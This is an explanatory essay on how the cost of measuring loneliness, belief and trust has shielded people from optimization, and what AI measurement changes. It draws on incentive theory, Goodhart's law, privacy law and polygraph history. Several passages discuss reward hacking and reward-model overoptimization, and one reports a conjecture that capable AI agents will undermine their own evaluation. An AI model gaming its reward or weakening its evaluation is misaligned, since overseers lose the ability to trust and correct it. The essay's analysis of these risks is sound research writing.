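# Human states protected by being hard to measure, and what happens as measurement improves

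## How being hard to measure can protect something

Some facts about people, such as how lonely they are, whether they have changed their minds and whom they trust, are hard to measure cheaply and often. This difficulty may have been an unplanned protection, because a company, a government or an AI system cannot easily push people toward a state it seldom observes. Researchers are now building instruments that estimate such states from phones, wearables and conversations, and better instruments would weaken the protection if it was real.

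A company that runs a chatbot can log the start and end of every conversation, so it knows to the second how long each user spends chatting. It learns about loneliness only from an occasional questionnaire, and only from the users who answer. If the company wants longer conversations, it can give two versions of the chatbot to two groups of users, compare their chat time after a week, keep the version with more, and repeat. It has no comparable way to deliberately make users more or less lonely.

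A real experiment came close to this arrangement. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They measured each participant's daily use, which averaged 5.32 minutes and ranged from 1.01 to 27.65. For loneliness, they compared questionnaire scores from the start and week 4. Participants given an emotionally engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for those who typed, so a company judging by minutes of use would have picked the voice. The loneliness results were more mixed. At equal time of use, people with the engaging voice ended slightly less lonely than those who typed, but people who spent more time each day ended lonelier. Participants chose how long to talk, so this link does not show whether more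 use caused loneliness or loneliness caused more use.

### Basic terms

A *target* is a human state that someone may want to change, such as loneliness, belief or trust. A *proxy* is a quantity that someone can record and use in place of the target. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes how the company treats frequent return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to its users. Usefulness is the target and return visits are the proxy, but a user who has grown dependent on the chatbot also returns.

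An *optimizer* is any person, organization or program that repeatedly changes what it does to raise a measured quantity. In a *closed loop*, a system that acts on people receives measurements of those same people. The chatbot company's weekly comparison of minutes is a closed loop, whether employees or software run it. A loneliness survey published by a university is not a closed loop if no product team uses it.

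*Validity* is how well a measure captures what its users take it to capture. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that nobody can measure an abstract concept directly. Researchers have to infer it from what they can observe, and they have no agreed true value to check the result against, so they collect several kinds of evidence, such as whether the measure looks reasonable and whether it predicts what it should. Evidence from one setting does not automatically apply to another, so researchers need to check the measure again for each new use.

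*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. The usual test is to measure the same people twice, although *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) notes that the two readings may also differ because the state itself changed. Minutes of use are highly reliable but have little validity as a measure of loneliness, since a long conversation may come from a lonely person or from someone working on a tax return.

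### How researchers have measured loneliness, belief and trust

The standard instrument for loneliness is a self-report scale, a fixed set of questions whose answers add up to a score. Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published theirs, with 20 items, in 1978. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, report that a 1980 revision reversed half of the items to avoid a systematic bias in how people respond, and that an eight-item form followed in 1987. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, print all eight items, including "I lack companionship" and "I can find companionship when I want it". Respondents answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (always). The second of these items is scored in reverse, so "always" earns four points for lacking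 companionship and one point for being able to find it. The total ranges from 8 to 32, though some researchers, including Fang and colleagues, report the average per item instead.

Xu and colleagues gave the short form to 3,480 Chinese students aged 10 to 19. Scores correlated at 0.713 with answers to the statement "I feel lonely". When 352 of the students retook the test within four weeks, their two scores correlated at 0.670. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports a correlation of 0.73 over a year for a later version of the full scale. Correlations of this size are good enough for comparing groups but rather poor for following one person. Scores in the ChatGPT experiment had a standard deviation of 0.77 on the 1-to-4 scale. If the students' retest figure held for those adults, the typical error in a single reading would be about 0.44 of a point (0.77 times the square root of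 1 − 0.67), though some of that error would be real change in how lonely people felt.

Measuring belief change requires ratings before and after, and a comparison group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 0-to-100 scale, talked with an AI model and rated the statements again. The effect of persuasion is the average final rating of people whom the model tried to persuade, minus the average final rating of a control group that had no such conversation. The control group is needed because ratings also drift for other reasons. If persuaded participants moved from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 52, the conversation accounts for ten of the twelve points. The result is a group average, because nobody can observe what a particular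 participant would have answered without the conversation.

The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Other researchers measure behavior as well as ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded who signed a petition, and its control group talked with the AI about neutral subjects such as recycling.

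The best-known survey question about trust comes from the General Social Survey, which has collected data on trust in the United States since 1972. Respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "can't be too careful". Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain in *Trust Games and Beyond* that critics object that these answers are not opposites, since the first is about other people's honesty and the second is about one's own caution. Many economists prefer to observe what people will risk on someone else's good faith. In the trust game, one player receives money and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return.

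Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, analyzed trust games played by 7,236 people in six countries. Each player started with 10 units of currency, and whatever the first player sent was tripled before it reached the second, a stranger. First players sent 60% on average, and second players returned 34% of what they then had. At those rates, the first player sends 6 units, the second then has 28 and returns about 9.5, and the first finishes with 13.5. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust, but generosity inflates it. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which first players sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when the second player could not return anything. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi consider the evidence mixed on whether survey answers agree with behavior in the game, though Kovacs and colleagues found a positive correlation.

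Studies of trust in machines have the same split. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by taking a system's advice. A person may have to rely on a system they distrust. Most studies use questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in artificial agents, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that inferred trust from decisions or actions.

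### What a measurement needs before it can drive optimization

An optimizer that works by repeated trial needs cheap, frequent measurements that register small differences, ideally for a single person or message, and that are available to a system that can act on them. Traditional methods of measuring human states meet these requirements much less well than a log of minutes spent.

| Measure | Cheap | Frequent | Fine-grained | Available to a system that can act |
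|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of chatbot use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each user and conversation | Yes |
| Eight-item loneliness scale | Little money, but respondents' time | No | For groups only | Rarely |
| Agreement ratings with a control group | No, researchers pay participants | No | For groups only | Mostly within experiments |
| Trust question in a survey | Yes, once a survey is running | No | No, one general answer | Rarely |
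| Trust game | No, players win real money | No | No, one decision about a stranger | Rarely |

Asking people more often does not fully solve the problem of infrequent measurement. Wu and colleagues gave the loneliness scale twice in a 17-week semester and note that repeated questionnaires tire people. Repetition can also change people's answers. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week of daily check-ins even in the control condition, perhaps because participants took the check-ins as a sign of care.

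Small effects are a separate obstacle, and they defeat even quantities that a company records for free. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from the streaming company Netflix, describes the problem. A subscription service knows exactly who cancels, yet most changes to its product shift cancellations so little that only very large experiments can detect the difference. Teams therefore turn to engagement, which reacts more readily. The number of people an experiment needs in each group is

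n = 2(z + 0.84)² × V / d²

where V is the variance of the measure between people, d is the effect to detect, z is the threshold for accepting a result (1.645 for a common choice) and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving d quadruples n. With the spread of loneliness scores in the ChatGPT experiment, detecting a shift of 0.05 of a point takes about 2,900 people per group, all of whom must fill in the questionnaire. Using their starting scores would reduce the number. A large company could manage that now and then, but hardly for every change it tries, so the difficulty slows an optimizer down without stopping it. (Economists have a related result, that noise in a measure weakens the incentives worth attaching to it.)

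*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term are worse at detecting movement in the long-term goal.

An optimizer can also get around the conditions by collecting the slow measurement once and training a program to predict it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with belief, using 56,283 conversations with ratings attached to train a reward model, an AI model whose scores are used to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The reward model predicted belief change at every turn of a conversation, and each prediction took little compute. The predictions went straight to the system doing the persuading, which sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies.

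### Unpursued and unnoticed

People do not optimize for a human state that nobody can measure, so being hard to measure protects it from deliberate pursuit. It does not protect the state from accidental damage, which goes unnoticed. For example, a chatbot company that maximizes the minutes people spend chatting may unintentionally make them lonelier, and its figures will look the same as if it had not.

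OpenAI has described a case in which long-term usefulness was neglected. A 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and the company withdrew it, changed how it used feedback and promised to better measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that current training methods in general respond to people's immediate preferences and ignore slow deterioration. They want models to estimate users' psychological states from what users write, and training to use those estimates as a reward. This would address the neglect, but it would also create a closed loop in which models are trained to influence states that had been out of reach because they were hard to measure. They concede that the estimates are weak so far, since people may be in distress without saying so.

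A company could instead keep such a number as an *audit measure*, used to check for harm and kept out of the process that optimizes the product. The same instrument may serve both uses. Whether people lose or gain from better measurement then depends on who holds the result and what they want. For example, a health service trying to reduce loneliness has different incentives from a business that earns more when lonely people stay online.

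### Claims that evidence can test

The idea that difficulty protects people combines five claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

1. Difficulty did hold optimizers back. Economic theory can say when it should, and history can supply cases in which observation became cheap and conduct changed. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls a cost of this kind a latent structural constraint. A past case counts for little unless it rules out duller explanations, such as that nobody stood to profit from the target.

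2. Instruments are improving. Validation studies bear on this by comparing a new instrument with an established one in the same people. Scale alone proves little. The researchers behind *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automatic classifiers for emotional cues over large numbers of real conversations, which shows that such measurement is feasible and leaves open how well a cue in a text reflects the state of its writer.

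3. Optimizers pursue a target once they can measure it. Laboratory experiments can show that this is possible. Only records of deployed products, such as company documents and internal tests, can show that it happens.

4. The result is harmful. Randomized experiments are the best evidence here, provided that the researchers judge the outcome by something other than the optimized score. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it, gives a reason to expect trouble: a system rewarded for low loneliness scores might teach people to give different answers. It might also make them less lonely.

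5. Rules can replace the lost difficulty. The evidence consists of statutes, their enforcement and the record of comparable rules elsewhere. It has to include costs, because a ban on measuring loneliness would also stop a company from finding out that its product makes people lonely.

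## Economic and statistical theory: why better measurement brings stronger optimization

Economists have worked out how strongly an employer should reward something it can measure only roughly. Their answer supports the idea that difficulty of measurement holds optimizers back, and it shows how quickly this restraint fades as measurement improves. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and must rely on a noisy measure of performance. With a single task, the reasoning has five steps.

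1. The worker chooses an amount of effort, e. It is worth e to the employer and costs the worker c·e²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last.
2. The employer observes e plus random noise of variance s, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each measured unit.
3. The worker adds effort until the cost of one more unit, c·e, equals the bonus, b. Effort is therefore b/c.
4. The bonus turns part of the wage into a gamble with variance b²·s. For a worker with risk aversion r, this is as bad as losing r·b²·s/2 for certain.
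5. The value left for the two of them to share is b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s/2. It is largest when b = 1/(1 + r·c·s).

If r = 2, c = 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, the best bonus rate is 1/9, so the worker keeps about 11 cents of every extra dollar of measured value. If the variance falls to 0.25, the best rate rises to 2/3. Effort rises in the same proportion, so better measurement alone makes the worker try six times as hard.

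A chatbot company that learned about its users' loneliness only from a small quarterly survey would be like the employer with a variance of 4. Paying a product team according to the survey would mostly reward luck, so the company would have good reason to tie little of the team's pay to it.

### Several tasks at once

Most jobs have several parts, and employers can measure some much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills and miss curiosity and higher-order thinking, and time spent on one leaves less for the other. The best bonus on test scores is then

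b = (v₁ − v₂·k/c₂) / (1 + r·s·(c₁ − k²/c₂))

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of extra effort on tested and untested teaching, c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which each becomes more tiring, and k is the extent to which work on one makes the other harder. Keep r = 2 and s = 0.25, and set both values and both costs to 1. With k = 0.5, the best bonus falls from 0.67 to 0.36. If untested teaching is worth twice as much as tested teaching, the best bonus is zero, and a perfect test would not change that, because the noise appears only in the lower half of the fraction. (The model assumes that teachers like their work up to a point, so some untested teaching happens without a bonus.)

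In a starker version, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. For a fixed price, the builder will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder spends all of those hours on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed price is best here, even if the builder does not mind risk.

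They also note that in the electronic components industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople was how hard the company found it to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchise holders paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus. Both patterns fit the model, though firms have other reasons for choosing employees over contractors.

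In each of these cases, whoever sets the reward also bears the loss when the unmeasured work suffers, as the homeowner does by living in a badly finished house. When a chatbot company rewards its teams for minutes of use, any resulting loneliness falls on the users, so the company has this reason for restraint only to the extent that lonely users cancel, complain or sue. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other remedies, restricting what workers may do and giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Dividing the tasks would be difficult for a chatbot because the same reply affects both how long a user stays and how the user feels afterwards.

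### Optimizers that do not mind risk

A program that adjusts a product is not risk-averse. Setting r to zero in the one-task formula gives a bonus rate of 1 at any level of noise, so the restraint that comes from risk aversion disappears. The incentive to favor the measured task remains. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the several-task model to AI agents and leave out risk aversion. They prove that if an agent has limited resources and its evaluation covers only some of the qualities its designers want, it puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation omits.

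The size of the distortion depends on how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' actual goals, influences the agent's behavior. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the score covers only one of them, and the evaluation has 80% of the influence while the designers' goals have 20%. The scored quality has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 96% of its effort into the scored quality and 4% into the other, although the designers would want an even split. The gap is smaller if work on one quality also improves the other.

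In this model, a score either covers a quality or does not, so noise has no role. But noise matters for an optimizer that learns from experiments, because it hides which changes worked.

### How many people an experiment needs

When the effect to detect, d, is measured in standard deviations, the formula for the size of an experiment simplifies to about 16/d² people per group. This uses a threshold of 1.96, which is stricter than the 1.645 used earlier. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations on loneliness is far too small for anyone to notice in a friend. Detecting it takes 6,400 answered surveys per group, and if only 1% of users answer, the company has to send the survey to 640,000 people per group.

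Now suppose that the company also records a passive proxy for everyone, such as a score computed from phone use, and that this proxy correlates at 0.2 with loneliness. A change that moves loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations moves the proxy by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Detecting that takes 160,000 people per group, a quarter of the number who would have to receive the survey. In general, the proxy needs fewer people whenever its squared correlation with the target is greater than the share of users who answer the survey. Here the squared correlation is 0.04 and the share who answer is 0.01. If 10% of users answered, the survey would need only 64,000 people per group, fewer than the proxy.

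The same proxy is nearly useless for judging one person, because knowing someone's score reduces the typical error in a guess about their loneliness by about 2%. But a service with 100 million users could run about 310 of these comparisons at once, with no user in more than one of them, and start again the following week. The proxy can therefore steer a product that millions use, so a measure's accuracy for individuals is a poor guide to what an optimizer can do with it.

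The calculation assumes that the survey measures loneliness perfectly, which it does not. It also makes the stronger assumption that the change affects the proxy only through the target. Suppose that a new feature makes users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, which would raise the proxy by 0.01, but also changes their phone use in a way that lowers the proxy by 0.02. The company sees a fall of 0.01 and concludes that the feature reduced loneliness. Testing the feature on more users would only make the company more confident in this mistake. The assumption also fails if loneliness and phone use are correlated because something else, such as unemployment, affects both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation in some reference population does not show that raising the proxy will raise the target. People have to check a proxy under the same interventions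 it will guide.

### Choosing the best of twelve

An optimizer can also generate many candidates, score them and use the one that scores highest, as the persuasion system described earlier did with at least 12 possible replies. If the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a random one. An optimizer that scores candidates with an imperfect proxy gains only part of this. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) use a simple model in *Photons = Tokens* to show that if the proxy is the target plus independent noise, the real share of the apparent gain is the square of the correlation between proxy and target. Noise also inflates the apparent gain by spreading out the scores, so the real gain is 1.63 times the correlation, in standard deviations of the candidates' true effects.

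| Correlation of proxy with target | Gain from best of 12 | Gain from best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 3.24 |

Doubling a proxy's correlation with its target improves the result as much as raising the number of candidates from 12 to 1,000. Computing power can make up for poor measurement by generating more candidates, but the number needed rises steeply as the correlation falls. To match what a perfect measure achieves with 12 candidates, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 needs about a thousand, and one with a correlation of 0.2 needs more than a quadrillion. Better measurement therefore helps a great deal in choosing the right message for a particular person at a particular moment, but it matters less to a company that can average over millions of users.

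A large gain on this scale may still be small for the user. If all 12 replies would leave the user about equally lonely, choosing among them changes little, however good the measure is.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

So far the optimizer has always gained something from the proxy, but Goodhart's law describes how this gain stops. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the observation and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse happens, and better measurement helps with some more than others.

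| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with loneliness | Does better measurement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores come partly from luck | A feature looks best because its test group happened to have a good week | Yes, less noise leaves less room for luck |
| Extremal | Optimization goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the proxy | People who message friends are less lonely, so an app pushes users to message for six hours a day | Partly, if researchers also collect data in the new range |
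| Causal | The optimizer's own action breaks the link between proxy and target | Reminders make users phone relatives more often, and they stay just as lonely | Only if someone measures the target itself after the change |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims games the measure | A team with a bonus for low loneliness scores coaches users to give cheerful answers | Not reliably, since a measure that matters more is more worth gaming |

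The regressional variant is the mildest. If the candidates' true effects have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an optimizer can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for expected luck. Manheim and Garrabrant maintain that it is unavoidable. Both can be right, because discounting corrects the forecast but does not recover the gain lost to noise. In this simple case, with bell-shaped noise, a higher score still means a better result on average, so optimizing harder does no harm.

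Something worse happened when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the matter with language models. They let one large reward model play the part of human judges and used its verdicts to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and watched what happened to the large model's score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. When they chose the best of many candidate answers, the true gain followed the curve

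gain = k·(p − q·k)

where k measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily produce, and p and q depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at k = p/(2q) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The curve, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to choices among up to 1,000 candidates, also predicted the results for 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller q, and proxies with more training data gave better true scores. Those with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons were hardly better than chance. If q halves and p stays the same, the optimizer can go twice as far before the gain peaks, and the peak is twice as high. Better measurement thus delayed the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the extremal variant. Their setup could not reveal errors in the judgments the proxies learned from. A model trained to predict answers to a loneliness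 questionnaire would likewise inherit the questionnaire's errors. They also did not test the adversarial variant, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their own evaluation less effective. If so, improvements in evaluation might not keep up.

An average correlation can also hide the errors that matter most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can become useless or harmful to the goal. For example, a program might estimate loneliness well from nearly all conversations but go badly wrong on a few odd phrases. It would do well in a validation study, but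 an optimizer that tried enough replies would find those phrases.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent good enough at maximizing a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the status quo with a suitable proxy that carries far less information. Costly measurement is arguably a limit of this kind, because a company that can check its progress only twice a year will not optimize very far. Cheap passive measurement removes the limit. If the new proxy is also less valid than the questionnaire it replaces, the company optimizes harder for something further from the true goal.

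### The case that difficulty is itself the danger

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an influential 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. Christiano worries about what happens to everything that stays hard to measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. But trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand why the advice is good.

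Christiano lists other pairs of this sort, such as raising reported life satisfaction versus helping people live good lives, or reducing reported crime versus preventing crime. The easier goal in each pair already has an advantage. Machine learning widens it, because a program can search through far more strategies than people can, as long as it has a result to compare them by.

For a while the substitutes work. Companies that pursue profit deliver things people want, and people get richer. Later, more of the profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police find it easier to create a false sense of security than to keep people safe. People notice some of these failures and improve the measures or add restrictions. Christiano expects these repairs to fail eventually, because society becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning unaided, and they hand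 the repairs to systems that use trial and error to pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that such a half-broken world would last. Shulman argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to undo things like manipulation by click-maximizing social media, and that people who had lost the power to undo them would soon lose everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

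### Whether the two views conflict

If loneliness being hard to measure protects people from optimizers, better measurement is a threat, but if it causes optimizers to neglect what matters, better measurement would help correct that neglect. The calculation with 12 candidates lets us compare the two dangers on one scale.

Suppose a chatbot company always keeps whichever of 12 changes adds the most minutes of use, and that the changes' effects on minutes and on loneliness have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The company then makes its users lonelier by 0.3 × 1.63 = 0.49 standard deviations of the changes' effects on loneliness, without ever measuring loneliness. A company that was trying to make users lonelier, but had a proxy with a correlation of only 0.2, would manage 0.33. The first company does more harm in this example because minutes are the better proxy for loneliness. With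 a perfect measure of loneliness, the second company would achieve 1.63, and a company that wanted only to reduce loneliness could reduce it by the same amount.

Being hard to measure therefore gives no protection against the 0.49, but it does rule out the 1.63, whichever way the company would have used it. Once it is clear who will hold the measurement, the two views no longer conflict over loneliness.

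They largely agree about belief. Christiano counts persuasion as an easy goal and helping someone find the truth as a hard one. A reward model that predicts belief change makes persuasion even easier, but its score doesn't measure whether the new belief is true. Better measurement of belief change therefore removes a protection and widens the gap Christiano fears between persuading people and helping them find the truth.

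Another reason to keep the questionnaire as an audit measure is that checking a product takes far fewer measurements than optimizing it. A company could keep last year's version for a random group of users and compare their loneliness with everyone else's once a year. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need 6,400 answered surveys from each group, or 12,800 in all. To choose among changes by their effect on loneliness, it would need that many for every change, or 3.84 million a year if it tested 300 changes. A slow and expensive questionnaire can therefore be good enough to show that a product is making people lonelier, but too slow to be of much use to a company trying to increase loneliness.

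## Legal theory and past cases: protections that rested on cost

A slow, expensive questionnaire restrains a company much as a law does, because both raise the cost of doing something. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, developed this comparison into a theory of how people can lose a protection without anyone repealing a law.

Surden builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who identified four things that restrain people: laws, prices, social norms, and physical or technical obstacles. A landowner who wants to keep strangers out can rely on trespass law, a fence, or both. People build fences on purpose, but other obstacles exist only because technology has not yet removed them. Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For example, the contents of a closed bag are private because passers-by cannot see through it. Legislatures have no reason to ban looking through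 bags while nobody can do it, but people might well want a ban if it became possible.

Surden draws on a legal theory in which a person has a right when other people have a duty to leave something alone. An obstacle that makes them leave it alone gives the person much the same protection. American court files, which the public may read, can contain Social Security numbers and financial details. When the files existed only on paper, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for them and search thousands of pages by hand, so hardly anyone did this on a large scale. Then courts put searchable files online, and the same details became easy to find.

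An obstacle can protect people better than a law. Some drivers break the speed limit despite the threat of a fine, but a car that cannot go faster than 100 miles per hour needs no police to keep it below that speed. When the obstacle is cost, though, the protection lasts only as long as the cost stays high. The price of a scanner can fall without the public decision needed to repeal a privacy law, and lawmakers may never have known that they were relying on the high price, because the conduct it prevented had not troubled anyone.

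Surden wants lawmakers to find such interests before a technology spreads, by asking three questions.

1. Which cost does the technology reduce?
2. What unwanted conduct has that cost been preventing?
3. What else could prevent this conduct while leaving other uses of the technology alone?

Surden applies the questions to RFID tags, small radio labels that shops attach to goods. A scanner can identify a tag from several feet away and through a closed bag, so the tags make it easier to learn what a stranger is carrying. Lawmakers could forbid such scanning or require encryption in the tags. RFID tags are now common in clothing, but there is little sign that strangers scan one another's bags, perhaps because few people would gain by it. The questions therefore identify conduct that has become easy, but we also have to ask who would want to engage in it.

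The third question matters because difficulty blocks good and bad conduct alike. The labor of searching paper files hindered identity thieves, but also journalists who wanted to compare different judges' sentences. Surden therefore recommends that any replacement restrain only what people know to be undesirable and permit the rest. Estimating how lonely a particular person is today is becoming easier. The difficulty of doing so has kept businesses from picking out people at their loneliest moments and doctors from noticing patients who need company, but a new rule could restrain only the businesses.

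### Obscurity, equilibrium and drift

In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) use *obscurity* for the protection people get when information about them is hard to find or understand. They argue that most disputes over government surveillance are about keeping it "hard but possible". People worry about cameras that record every license plate and reveal patterns in everyone's movements at almost no cost, but few want to stop the police from ever learning where a suspect drove.

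The effort it takes to understand data is an especially important protection for human states. A chatbot company may already hold years of conversations that reveal how lonely its users are, but nobody has time to read them all. A program that scores the conversations for loneliness removes this obstacle without collecting anything new, so a rule that covers only data collection would not apply to it.

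Courts, like legislatures, can respond when information becomes easier to get. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains many decisions about police searches this way. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and Kerr argues that the Supreme Court tightens this protection when technology makes evidence much easier to get and loosens it when technology makes evidence much harder to get. For example, police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, but not to search a car, which gave criminals a new way to move and hide things. Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr has since cited two decisions on phone searches and phone location records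 as proof that the Court has adopted the method.

Surden wants lawmakers to act early, while Kerr wants the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because judges who step in early are likely to misjudge what needs restoring. A recent case shows a drawback of waiting. In 2019, police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of a credit union. Such requests grew from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020, according to Alston and Carugati in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (2026). In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that getting the suspect's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The 6-to-3 decision limits such warrants without banning them, as Macdonald explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*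 (2026). By then Google had changed how it stored the data, which made the technique largely obsolete.

Alston and Carugati doubt that corrections of this kind can keep up. They define *opacity* as how much of people's lives the state cannot in fact see, regardless of legal protections. Courts and legislatures sometimes protect privacy too much and sometimes too little, but Alston and Carugati argue that the effects of protecting it too little last longer. An overly protective rule can be undone later, and collection then begins, but agencies usually keep the data they gathered under a lax rule even after the rule changes. The US government was collecting telephone records in bulk by 2006, and when Congress restricted the practice in 2015, it left the existing records in place. If this is typical, opacity will decline even when lawmakers err equally often in each direction.

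The argument rests on American examples and a stylized model, and nobody has measured opacity directly. But a similar loss of protection could happen with companies. A program that has learned to predict loneliness from old questionnaires will keep predicting it after a law forbids new ones. Fourth Amendment cases would not help there, because the amendment restrains only the government.

### Difficulties that nobody should want back

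Some accidental difficulties protected things that were not worth keeping. Before police had roadside breath tests, the difficulty of measuring intoxication was a latent structural constraint that protected drunk drivers, and hardly anyone wants to restore it. Alston and Carugati acknowledge that citizens have often asked the state to see more. Their examples include alerts for missing children, simpler tax filing and cameras that help find stolen cars.

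The baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. How much privacy people had in 1990 depended on the technology of 1990, so the fact that they had it is a weak reason for giving it back. Surden accepts part of this, and treats whether a given obstacle protected a real privacy interest as a policy question that the theory cannot resolve. The theory supports the more modest conclusion that lawmakers should decide the question openly instead of leaving it to whoever sells the new instrument. People may also have made plans around the old level of protection, which is a practical reason to take it seriously. Someone who testified in a divorce case in 1985, for example, could reasonably expect that neighbors would not read the transcript.

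The objection is strong for loneliness, belief and trust, because the difficulty of measuring them hinders manipulation but also hides harm. The case for replacing the lost protection therefore has to depend on how people use better instruments, and three older examples give some idea of how they do.

### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure during questioning. John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, built an early version in 1921. The examiner compares reactions to relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money?", with reactions to questions that would make almost anyone uneasy. The instrument measures arousal, which may come from lying or from the fear of losing a job.

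In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reviewed ten field studies of polygraph tests in criminal investigations. Examiners correctly classified an average of 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent people. They wrongly judged 19% of innocent people to be lying, and the remaining tests were inconclusive. The share of innocent people correctly cleared ranged from 12.5% to 94% across the studies. The agency found very little research on using the test to screen job applicants, although employers used it heavily for this purpose.

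Suppose the averages did hold for job applicants, and 50 of 1,000 applicants had stolen from a previous employer. The test would catch 43 of them but would also label 181 honest people as liars, so about four out of five applicants who failed would be honest.

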